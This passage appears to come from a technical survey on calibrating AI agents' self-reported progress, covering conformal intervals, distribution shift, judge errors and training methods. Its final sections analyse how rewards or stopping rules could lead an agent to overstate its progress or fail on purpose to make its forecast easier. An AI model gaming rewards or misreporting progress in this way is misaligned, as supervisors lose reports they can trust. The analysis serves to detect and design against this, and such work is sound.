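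The certified threshold of 0.85 in the invented example could be this bad or worse. If the agent stopped early in 40 of the 200 runs, 12 premature stops would be 30% of them. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 10% of stops are premature, the team has to apply the test to those 40 runs alone, and a single premature stop among them would make certification fail. Even with no premature stops, the team needs at least 29 early stops, which takes about 145 runs if the agent stops early in a fifth of them.

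Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, tested programs that classify a stream of data before it ends. They counted an error when the program was wrong at the early stop but would have been right with the full stream, and set a target error rate of 10%. On a dataset called Crop, a stopping rule calibrated over all cases had an error rate of 8.6% overall but 17.1% among the earliest fifth of its stops.

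The remedy uses a separate threshold for each time step. It chooses candidate thresholds on half of the calibration data, then uses the other half to test whether the error rate stays below the target among the cases stopped by each point in time. The tests begin with a rule that can stop only at the last step, then allow earlier and earlier stops. On Crop, this method lowered the error rate among the earliest fifth of stops to 5.7%. It also stopped sooner on average, after 45% of the stream instead of 58%, probably because separate thresholds are more flexible than a single one.

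The stricter guarantee can make a model stop much later. When the language model Vicuna-13B read long texts to answer multiple-choice questions, the rule calibrated over all cases stopped after 48% of the text on average, and the stricter rule stopped after 83%. Much of that difference came from the first rule stopping very early on some questions, where too many of the answers were wrong.

### Error budgets for each turn

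*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents MiCP, a conformal method for agents that search for information over several turns. At each turn, the agent samples 15 answers to the question, and the software groups those that mean the same thing. The search stops if the samples agree strongly enough. MiCP then returns a set of candidate answers, which can include "Can't Answer" only after the last turn.

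A stop is premature if the correct answer hasn't yet appeared among the samples, because the final set then can't contain it. MiCP gives each turn t its own allowance αₜ for such stops, subject to

Σₜ (1 − aₜ)αₜ ≤ (1 − a)α.

Here aₜ is the share of the questions still running whose correct answer is available at turn t, and a is the share whose correct answer appears at any turn. If a is 0.7 and α is 0.1, premature stops can account for 3 of the 10 percentage points of error allowed. The other 7 are for correct answers that appear among the samples but too rarely to enter the final set. The amount allowed for premature stops is chosen by searching over possible allocations on separate questions.

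The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-4o-mini on five question-answering benchmarks, with at most three turns. Each benchmark supplied 900 questions, split equally among choosing the allocation, calibrating and testing. Coverage was at or above the target in almost every case for values of α from 0.05 to 0.25.

The average number of turns fell modestly, from 3 to between 2.5 and 2.9 in most cases. The lowest average was 1.78, for Qwen on questions generated from templates, while GPT-4o-mini never stopped early on one benchmark. Some answer sets were too large to be useful. Qwen's averaged 43 candidates on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. Early stopping made the sets smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons and larger in five.

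MiCP's guarantee applies to an agent's answers, not its progress. An agent could stop after finding a small fraction of the relevant material, and the guarantee would still hold if its set contained the correct answer. That is enough for a factual question but not for a literature review, where the user needs to know what is missing.

Dividing the allowed miss rate unequally among checks could still be useful for progress reports. If nobody would accept a stop in the first half of a run with ten checks, the team can ignore the first five checks and divide the whole 10% among the other five. Each of those then gets a miss rate of 2% instead of 1%, and the minimum number of calibration trajectories falls from 99 to 49.

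## When does calibration fail to carry over to new tasks and models?

An interval half-width computed from past cases is reliable for a new case only if the old and new cases are exchangeable. Ordinary changes in how a team uses an agent can break that condition. Coverage then falls without warning because the intervals look the same as before.

### Several reports from one task

Suppose a team has five finished tasks with 20 reports each, and the size of the agent's error stays constant within each task. The team calibrates 90% intervals on ten reports from each task and tests them on the other 50. With 50 calibration cases, k = ⌈51 × 0.9⌉ = 46, so the half-width is the error from the worst of the five tasks. The intervals cover all 50 test reports, but they miss on a sixth task whenever its error is the largest of the six, so coverage on new tasks is 5/6, or 83%.

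Splitting the data by task instead of by report exposes the problem. The team then has to count tasks, and it has only five, while a 90% target requires at least nine.

Kim and colleagues don't mention keeping collections from the same article together when they split SeekerGym's pool. With a random split, an article that supplies five collections has about a 94% chance of appearing in both halves. The reported coverage therefore mostly describes articles that appear in both halves, though with 120 articles, coverage on new ones probably differs little.

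The simplest solution is to draw one report at random from each task, which discards most of the data. Hierarchical conformal prediction, which Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, developed for data that come in groups, uses every report. If there are K calibration tasks and task k has Nₖ reports, each error from that task gets the weight

1 / ((K + 1)Nₖ).

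The remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) goes to the new task, whose error counts as infinite because it is still unknown. The half-width is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

With 19 tasks, for example, each task has a total weight of 1/20. Each report has a weight of 1/60 in a run with three reports and 1/300 in a run with 15, so long runs don't count more than short ones. The 19 tasks have a combined weight of 0.95, so for a 90% target the half-width must cover 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, of the calibration weight.

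Lee and colleagues compared several methods against a target of 80% on simulated data. The method called "pooling" in the table averages the groups' error distributions but reserves no weight for the new group.

| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups | Width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
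| One case per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

With ten groups, pooling falls short of the target coverage and the hierarchical method exceeds it. Drawing one case per group comes closest on average, but its coverage varies more across trials. With 50 groups, the choice of method makes little difference.

The hierarchical guarantee also requires the cases within each group to be exchangeable. If an agent overestimates its progress more towards the end of a run, its reports aren't exchangeable, so the guarantee covers a report from a randomly chosen moment in a new run but not one from a specific moment, such as the last report. To cover every report, the team has to treat the whole run as one case. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same approach to control the risks of agents' tool use, and shows that the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way as long as complete runs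 are exchangeable.

A team may have already checked a few cases from the group it wants predictions for, such as three earlier tasks in the same customer's codebase. The original hierarchical method can't use these cases. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that some of them adjust the prediction for that group and the rest help calibrate it. The proof assumes that cases within a group are independent draws, which is more plausible for separate tasks in one codebase than for successive reports in one run.

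### Artificial partial work and live runs

Random sampling makes SeekerGym's partial collections exchangeable with one another, which is enough for the benchmark's own test, but it doesn't make them exchangeable with live searches. A typical live search ends with between 30% and 50% of the passages, and only about a fifth of the partial collections fall in that range. In the worst case, all the misses would be in that fifth, and coverage would still be 90% on the benchmark but only 50% for those searches.

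The gaps also differ, because a random selection has gaps throughout the article, whereas a live search misses whatever the agent didn't think to look for. If the same agent then estimates how complete its collection is, it may overlook the same subjects again. Reports from live searches are therefore probably more optimistic than reports on random selections, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. One report from each of a few dozen live searches would be enough for a first comparison, since the benchmark already shows which passages are missing.

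### A new mix of tasks

In the earlier example, a single half-width of 0.099 covered 99% of the bug fixes but only about 10% of the migrations, whose errors ranged up to 1. Overall coverage was still 90% because migrations made up only a tenth of the tasks. If migrations rise to 30% of the tasks, the same half-width covers only 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 72%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task.

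A change in task difficulty can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If progress reports follow the same pattern, subtracting a bias measured on hard tasks would make reports on easy tasks less accurate.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a new mix by giving more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. The weight w(x) is the share of cases like x among new tasks divided by their share in the calibration set. Here it is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, for bug fixes and 0.3/0.1, or 3, for migrations. For a new case x, calibration case i then counts for

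w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new case's own share again goes to an infinite error. With plenty of data, the half-width becomes 0.67, which covers all the bug fixes and 67% of the migrations, for 90% overall.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target had 90.2% coverage on similar test cases but 82.2% on a test set with a deliberately altered mix. Using the correct weights raised coverage on the altered set to 90.8%.

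The price is a smaller effective calibration set, because a few heavily weighted cases determine the result. A common estimate of the effective size is

(Σw)² / Σw².

For 90 bug fixes and ten migrations, this gives 10,000/144, or about 69 cases instead of 100. The loss can look much worse in formal guarantees for a particular calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one kind of input has a weight of 21 and everything else about 0.99. Any bound that scales with the largest weight effectively divides the size of that calibration set by 21.

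A team can estimate the weights by counting task types among its new runs, without measuring their true progress. But the method assumes that errors within each type follow the same distribution as before. It also can't help with task types missing from the calibration set.

Calibrating each type separately is often better when there are enough cases. The half-widths are then 0.09 for bug fixes and 0.90 for migrations. Each type has 90% coverage whatever the mix, and under the new mix the average half-width is 0.33, half that of the weighted method. Weighting is more useful when there are too many types to calibrate separately, or when a continuous quantity such as task length has changed.

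### A changed prompt or an updated model

A new prompt can't be corrected for by reweighting the tasks, because it changes the agent's errors on each task. Suppose the errors are spread evenly from −0.20 to +0.20, so a 90% interval has a half-width of 0.18. If a new sentence in the prompt asks the agent to sound encouraging and every report rises by 0.10, the errors then run from −0.10 to +0.30, and the interval's coverage drops to 70%.

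Changing less visible settings can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It tested eight models under 12 configurations on four benchmarks with a fixed list of possible answers. Calibrating and testing under the same configuration could substantially overstate the coverage users would get under another one, by an amount that depended on the model and the dataset. A team that switches to a more heavily quantized version of the same model should therefore check its intervals again.

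Progress reports can change a lot between model generations. On the telecom tasks described earlier, GPT-5.5 was usually wrong mid-task and right at the end, while GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task but often failed to report completion. A correction that raised GPT-5.5's mid-task reports would have made Astra's less accurate.

Smaller model updates may harm calibration less. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model to estimate how confident a language model should be in its answers, then applied it to versions of the language model from other stages of the same training. It still separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.87 to 0.89), with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.12. Results were less consistent for some later versions trained by a different method. This is only weak support for reusing a progress calibration, because the estimates concerned confidence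 in answers and came from a separate model instead of self-reports.

After an update, a team has many old cases and few new ones. A 2023 result by Barber and others, which Campos and colleagues describe in their survey, gives a lower limit on coverage when the cases aren't exchangeable. If case i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, coverage is at least

1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ).

Here dᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of the data changes if case i and the new case trade places.

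Suppose there are 45 cases from before the update, each with d = 0.3, and five from after it, with d = 0. The five new cases alone are too few for a 90% interval. Giving all 50 cases a weight of 1 guarantees only 64% coverage. Lowering the weight of the old cases to 0.1 raises this to 77%, but the half-width must then be the largest error in the whole set. Nobody knows the dᵢ in practice, so the formula is more useful as a reason to favour recent cases than as a way to calculate coverage. Once the team has measured nine new runs, it can drop the old ones and get the full 90% guarantee.

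### Adjusting the intervals as results come in

A team that expects frequent changes can instead adjust its intervals continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the miss rate used to compute each half-width. After interval t, the new rate is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the rate and so widens the next interval, while each success narrows it slightly.

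For example, take a target miss rate of α = 0.1, a step size of γ = 0.05 and 99 calibration cases. The first half-width is the 90th smallest error. If the first interval misses, the rate becomes

0.10 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055,

and the half-width rises to the 95th smallest error. If the second interval contains the truth, the rate becomes

0.055 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.060,

and the half-width falls to the 94th. It takes nine successes to cancel one miss, which is why the long-run miss rate settles at 10%.

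This works without any assumption about how the data change, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker because it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream. Misses could still cluster in the days after each model update. A method could even meet a 90% target by giving the full range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth.

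The average can also take a long time to settle. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T intervals, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With γ = 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.1, the limit is 19/T, or 19 percentage points after 100 runs and 1.9 points after 1,000. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it is still 18 points after 1,000 runs. Larger steps tighten the limit but make the widths vary more.

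The method also requires checking whether each interval contained the true value. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility, which is known by the next day. Determining an agent's true progress, however, may take hours of inspection. A team that can inspect only a tenth of its runs could choose them at random and update after each one, but adaptation would take about ten times as many runs. Inspecting only the runs that look suspicious would bias the updates.

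### Quality scores for 50 agents

In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) applied the adaptive method to quality scores for agents, rather than to the agents' own reports. They scored the quality of 50 agents every hour, based on benchmark results, adoption, online sentiment and the health of each project's software community. They then forecast each score up to 72 hours ahead, with intervals designed to cover the true score 80% of the time. The true score arrived automatically, so feedback was always available.

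New releases caused the main distribution shifts. After a release of Windsurf, a coding tool, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over the next 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage during that period. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the fixed ones, a small drawback given their protection against lost coverage.

Average coverage across the agents was 80.4%, but it was lower for the 15 volatile agents, whose ratings differed widely between online platforms. For these agents, Gao and colleagues report that a shared half-width gave 64.6% coverage and a separate one gave 80.4%, with intervals 22% wider on average. The improvement is plausible, but the figures conflict. Gao and colleagues count five volatile agents with coverage below 75% in one place and 11 in another. And if the other 35 agents had about 80% coverage,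 as they state, the overall average would have been about 75%, not 80.4%.

### What 90% overall can hide

The most important progress reports to check are those that put the task near completion, because people act on them. Suppose 20 of 200 test reports are misses, so overall coverage is 90%. If 40 of the reports are 0.90 or higher and 14 of the misses are among them, coverage is 65% for that group and 96% for the rest. Misses may well concentrate among the high reports, since an agent is more likely to give a very high report when it is overestimating.

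Vovk proved, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case without further assumptions. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. Aiming for 99% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be 1% of all cases and so at most 10% of the group. But 99% intervals are usually very wide and need at least 99 calibration cases, and the paper proves that no method can do much better.

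The difficulty is in providing the guarantee for every group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that separate calibration provides it for a short list of groups fixed in advance, so a team can calibrate reports of 0.90 and above separately from the rest. The intervals may be discouragingly wide, but the guarantee will hold for the reports that matter most. The team should choose the cut-off before it looks at where the misses fell.

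### Missing reports

Agents often omit requested reports. If a team excludes those cases from its test, the coverage figure applies only to the times when the agent did report.

Missing reports can stay within the coverage guarantee if each is given the interval from 0 to 1, which always contains the true value. The team can calibrate on the reports it has so that at least 90% of those are covered, and coverage over all requests is then even higher. However, this makes the average interval wider. If 30% of reports are missing and the other intervals are 0.50 wide, the average width is 0.65.

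Counting missing reports as successes in the calibration set too would be a mistake. If 30% of reports are missing, covering 86% of the actual reports would be enough to reach 90% coverage overall, so the supervisor would get intervals that are too narrow whenever the agent did report.

Sometimes the true progress is missing instead, for example because a run was too long to inspect. Leaving such runs out makes the calibration set unrepresentative. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports this problem for success forecasts on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where keeping only the complete runs removed 47% of the sample. The removed runs were about three times as long as the others.

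A cautious remedy is to assign each case with an unmeasured error the largest error it could have. A report of 0.70 can be off by at most 0.70, so its score is 0.70. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the half-width will be no larger than the largest measured error if at most nine cases are scored this way. With ten or more, the half-width may depend on the assumed errors.

### True progress labelled by an imperfect judge

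Many teams will have to rely on a judge, either a person or another language model, to label how much progress was made. The interval then has a 90% chance of containing the judge's label for the new case, which may differ from the true progress.

Random mistakes by the judge usually make the measured errors larger, so the intervals come out too wide. Mistakes that the judge shares with the agent are more dangerous because they make the measured errors smaller. Suppose an agent reports 0.90 when the true progress is 0.60, and a judge built on the same model overlooks the same missing feature and answers 0.85. The measured error is then 0.05 instead of 0.30. If this happens often, the intervals will be far too narrow, and testing them against the same judge's labels won't reveal the problem.

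If the team knows how accurate the judge is, it can widen the intervals to allow for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge's label is within 0.10 of the true progress in at least 95% of cases, and the original interval covers the label in at least 95% of cases. If the team adds 0.10 to the half-width, the wider interval can miss the true progress only when the original interval misses the label or the label is off by more than 0.10. Each happens in at most 5% of cases, so the wider interval covers the true progress in at least 90%.

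The team has to establish the judge's accuracy on the same kind of task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence hadn't tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. To be 95% sure that the judge is off by more than 0.10 in fewer than 5% of cases, the team would have to inspect at least 59 random cases and find no such error. The team could instead use those 59 cases as the calibration set and do without the judge.

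## Can models be made to report progress more accurately?

A correction fitted after the fact can use only the information already in the report. To get more information, a team has to change how the report is produced, either by training the agent or by taking the estimate from another source. Researchers have tried both, but mostly for success forecasts.

### A reward for honest numbers

Training needs a reward that is highest when the model states its actual estimate. For a success forecast, the usual choice is the Brier score, (q − Y)², where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. If the true probability of success is p, the expected score is

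p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected score is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

The absolute error |q − Y| lacks this property. At p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.42 for an honest forecast but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to exaggerate.

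Squared error works the same way for a reported fraction. If the agent reports ĉ and its true progress is c, then given everything the agent has seen, the expected value of (ĉ − c)² is (ĉ − E[c])² + Var(c). The best report is therefore E[c], the average of the possible values of c weighted by their probabilities. If an agent can't tell whether its last edit worked, and is equally likely to have done 0.60 or 0.80 of the task, it should report 0.70.

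The outcome of a run labels all the forecasts made during it, but labeling a reported fraction of progress requires measuring true progress at every scored checkpoint. None of the studies below trained an agent's reports on measured task progress.

### Training forecasts on outcomes

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its own attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model tried each task six times, and at every step it chose an action and stated the chance, q, that the run would succeed. Each step received a reward of 1 − (q − Y)² for the forecast, where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, in addition to the reward for completing the task. The training algorithm reinforced steps that received more than the average reward for that task.

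On 128 new tasks, four variants of this reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

The forecasts also became somewhat better at distinguishing successes from failures. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still solved about 19% to 20% of tasks, so improving the forecasts didn't make it worse at the tasks themselves.

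The gains carry over to new tasks in the same simulation, but they seem to come from recognising hard tasks sooner. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the *same* task, no variant was detectably better than the untrained agent.

Hathidara also describes a transfer to TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, but this involved retraining the agent there. AUROC within a task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, though a control run left it unclear whether the forecast reward was responsible. Results from a third environment, the simulated shop WebShop, were inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its live runs. Nobody tested the forecasts of an agent trained in one environment in another.

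The difference between detecting hard tasks and detecting failing runs affects much of the research on predicting agents' failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs but 0.50 within each task. In the data the paper studied, more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs compared in a typical AUROC came from different tasks or different models.

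Among runs of the same task, monitors that looked at the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile at scores of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A progress report has to describe the current run, so knowing only which tasks are hard does not help an agent report its progress.

### Estimates from outside the agent

Many teams can't retrain their agent because they only rent access to it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead train a small logistic regression model on records of finished runs to estimate the probability of success. Its inputs are 48 features of the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own tokens, such as how much they varied within a step, how they changed between steps, and how high they were in the first and last steps.

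The table compares this calibrator with the agent's stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a very hard exam covering many subjects (HLE). It uses the version of the calibrator that keeps only the most useful features.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
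| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the first two benchmarks, the calibrator also got noticeably better at separating successes from failures, which recalibrating the stated confidence could not have done. On HLE, nearly all the gain was in calibration.

How well a calibrator transfers depends on which benchmarks it is trained and tested on. One trained on SimpleQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.070 on another fact-finding benchmark, slightly better than the 0.082 of a calibrator trained on that benchmark itself, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.304. A calibrator trained on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro had an even higher ECE on HLE, 0.504.

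A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks together had a lower ECE on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks it had never seen, than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142). The one trained on GAIA had the higher AUROC, though, at 0.686 compared with 0.647. The method also requires token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses memory instead of a trained calibrator. Before each action, a critic (a language model with fixed weights) estimates the probability that the action will advance the task. When the run ends, a model reads the whole record five times and labels each step as productive or unproductive by majority vote. The software stores each label with the situation, the action and the critic's original estimate. For each new action, it gives the critic the two most similar productive cases and the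 two most similar unproductive ones.

Zeng and colleagues tested this method on web, phone and command-line tasks with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next. It matched or beat six other training-free methods on both ECE and AUROC in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. Its results were still far from precise, with ECE between 0.16 and 0.32 and AUROC between 0.64 and 0.78.

The memory mainly improved calibration. On the web benchmark Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, removing it raised ECE from 0.176 to 0.318 but lowered AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.672. Showing the critic only productive cases gave an ECE of 0.241, so the unproductive cases contributed substantially. Labels made in hindsight were a decent substitute for true labels, achieving 95% of their ECE improvement on Mind2Web and 61% on a phone benchmark.

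Neither method estimates the fraction done. The calibrator predicts whether the task succeeded and the critic judges single steps, but a run whose steps are all productive could be 10% or 90% complete. Both ideas could be adapted, though neither paper tried this. A memory could store past progress reports alongside measured progress, and the 48 features could help predict how far off a report is, which a difficulty estimate for conformal intervals must do.

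### Learning from hindsight

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, trained agents to report their progress as a percentage. They first ran a pilot study on 256 WebShop tasks, in which the agent had to estimate its progress before choosing each action. This lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent mistook an available colour for one it had already selected and estimated its progress at 80%.

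Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt for the estimate included two past runs as examples, which the same model had annotated with percentages after seeing how they ended. Some of the gain came from the runs themselves, because the same examples with random percentages gave 57.8% and 45.3%. The remaining gap of about two points could easily be chance with this many tasks.

The RePro training method has the agent estimate its progress at each step during a run, then estimate it again for every step after seeing the outcome. The agent is rewarded when the two sets of estimates agree, and also when the estimates made after the run rise from step to step. In three sizes of Qwen2.5, RePro raised the success rate on WebShop by 5.8 to 11.6 percentage points compared with reinforcement learning that only prompted the agent to estimate its progress.

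RePro makes agents better at the task, but it is unknown whether it makes their reports more accurate, because WebShop doesn't measure partial progress. Ma and colleagues instead compared average estimates in successful and failed runs. The gap was between 0 and 2 points for the baseline and between 6 and 32 points for RePro. But the baseline agent made its estimates during the run, while the RePro agent made them afterwards, when it already knew the result. A wide gap also isn't clearly a sign of accuracy, since two runs can be equally far along at step five even if one of them later fails.

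Two progress estimates by the same model can agree and both be wrong. One RePro agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt, put its progress at 100%, and eventually bought the wrong item. An agent that makes the same mistake in its live and hindsight estimates still gets the full reward for agreement.

Training on task success alone doesn't seem to produce informative progress reports. In more than 99% of the largest baseline model's runs, the estimates barely changed for at least half of the steps.

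### Training on the length of the reasoning

In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) fine-tuned small models to write a percentage after each segment of their mathematical reasoning. They defined progress as the share of the final reasoning length written so far, which can be calculated without human annotation. During training, they hid some of the earlier percentages so that the models couldn't just count them.

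The best model's reports had a mean absolute error of 0.161, and 0.157 on logic and spatial puzzles unlike its training problems. If the reports were evenly spaced, always writing 50% would give an error of about 0.25. The model's reports were also more accurate than estimates based on the typical length of a solution.

Of these studies, this is the closest to supervised training on a fraction, and the same procedure would work with measured task progress as the label. In agent work, length has the same weakness as elapsed time, since it can increase without any progress on the task. Even for pure reasoning, the target is partly unpredictable, because the model can continue the same half-finished solution several times and finish quickly in some runs and slowly in others.

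### Reading progress from internal activations

An agent's network might contain a more accurate estimate of the agent's progress than the one the agent reports. Researchers look for such an estimate by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the network's internal activations.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained probes to predict which of ten equal segments of the reasoning each token belongs to. The best probe on Qwen3-4B chose the right segment 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and was off by 1.1 segments on average. On reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which the training data excluded, its average error was 2.0 segments, compared with 2.5 for always choosing a middle segment. The probe may have learned little more than the token's position and the usual length of a solution.

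Other probes are trained on labels that are related to the share of work done but don't measure it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains probes on models that control robots, using the share of time remaining as the label. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains probes to classify success or failure at each step of an agent's run.

Two findings suggest limits on how accurate progress reports can become. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), activations at the start of a chain of reasoning generally contain little information about how the rest will unfold. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, early in a run, probes and other monitors were poor at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from attempts at the same task that would fail.

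In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used probes that could often predict from the prompt alone what a model would do, such as whether it would decline to answer. When the probes could abstain unless they were confident, their predictions about declining were right more than 90% of the time. But the probes did worse when the model's output was longer, and they couldn't predict whether its answer would be wrong.

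That failure seems the most relevant to progress. Whether the model will decline to answer depends on the model, but true progress, like the correctness of an answer, depends more on facts the model may not have. For example, if a mop falls and the agent doesn't notice, a probe can't find any record of the fall in the agent's activations.

### A new reporter needs new calibration data

Training an agent to report progress more accurately can make existing intervals less reliable. The earlier agent's errors ran from +0.10 to +0.30, so the team subtracted 0.20 from each report and used a half-width of 0.09. Suppose training removes the bias, and the new errors run from −0.10 to +0.10. If the team keeps its old correction, the corrected errors run from −0.30 to −0.10, so every interval misses and coverage falls from 90% to zero.

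In one of Hathidara's training runs, average confidence fell from 0.71 at the start to 0.54 after 28 rounds, 0.29 after 60 and about 0.15 at the end. Calibration data collected at any of these points would be wrong for the others.

As with a fitted correction, the team can't calibrate on the tasks it used for training. It needs runs that the *new* agent has finished on other tasks, with measured progress. Having the new agent report on old runs isn't a full substitute, because it might never have reached those situations itself.

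Outside estimators require less work in this respect. If the agent stays the same and the team changes only the calibrator or the critic, it can compute the new estimates on stored runs whose true progress it already knows, as long as it didn't use those runs to build the estimator. A critic with a growing memory is an exception because it changes after every task. Over a stream of 150 tasks, the difference in cumulative ECE between Zeng and colleagues' critic and one without a memory grew to 0.142. To keep the conformal guarantee, the team would have to freeze the memory before calibrating.

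### Can rewards teach a model to exaggerate?

A proper scoring rule favours honesty only if the report has no other effect on the reward. Suppose training also pays a bonus of b times the reported progress, so that the total is bĉ − (ĉ − c)². The best report is then

ĉ = E[c] + b/2.

With b = 0.2, the agent does best by overstating its progress by 0.10 every time.

A stopping rule can have a similar effect. Suppose the run ends when the agent reports 0.90, and ending it saves the agent 0.01 in penalties for further steps. Overstating by 0.10 adds 0.10² = 0.01 to the expected squared error, so an agent whose expected progress is between 0.80 and 0.90 scores better by exaggerating. Agents in that range would all report exactly 0.90, and the supervisor could no longer tell them apart.

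Rewarding accurate forecasts can change how an agent does the task as well as what it reports, because the expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast, p(1 − p), is smaller when the outcome is more predictable. Suppose the reward is 1 for success plus 2 × (1 − (q − Y)²) for the forecast, where q is the forecast probability of success and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.30 + 1.58 = 1.88 if it tries and forecasts honestly, but gets 2 if it fails on purpose and forecasts 0. With equal weights for success and the forecast, trying always has the higher expected reward. Hathidara used equal weights, and the success rate hardly changed.

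These calculations show which strategies the rewards favour, but there is little evidence on whether trained agents would find and use them. In the most relevant experiment, Ma and colleagues tested a variant that used the agent's own live progress estimate as its reward at each step. Compared with progress prompts alone, average success changed by between −12.9 and +6.0 points across six combinations of model and task. Ma and colleagues don't report whether the estimates rose, so the large drop in one combination may have had another cause.

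Hathidara's results show that rewards can greatly change the numbers an agent reports. The idea that agents exaggerate their progress to earn reward or stop sooner remains a conjecture, and the errors in the household and telecom studies can be explained without it. A stopping rule added after training gives the agent no reward to learn from, so it could encourage exaggeration only if the agent had already learned to exaggerate or worked out during the run what effect its report would have.

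The conjecture would be fairly easy to test. A team could train two copies of an agent, score both the same way for accuracy, let the reports end the run for only one of them, and compare their signed errors just below the threshold. Until someone does this, a cautious design would score reports during training at randomly chosen checkpoints where they have no other effect, and measure true progress from the environment. If the agent still exaggerates by a constant amount, the team can measure that bias in calibration runs under the same stopping rule and subtract it. This correction doesn't work for reports bunched at the threshold, because runs with different true progress then have nearly the same report.

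## When should outside evidence replace or check the report?

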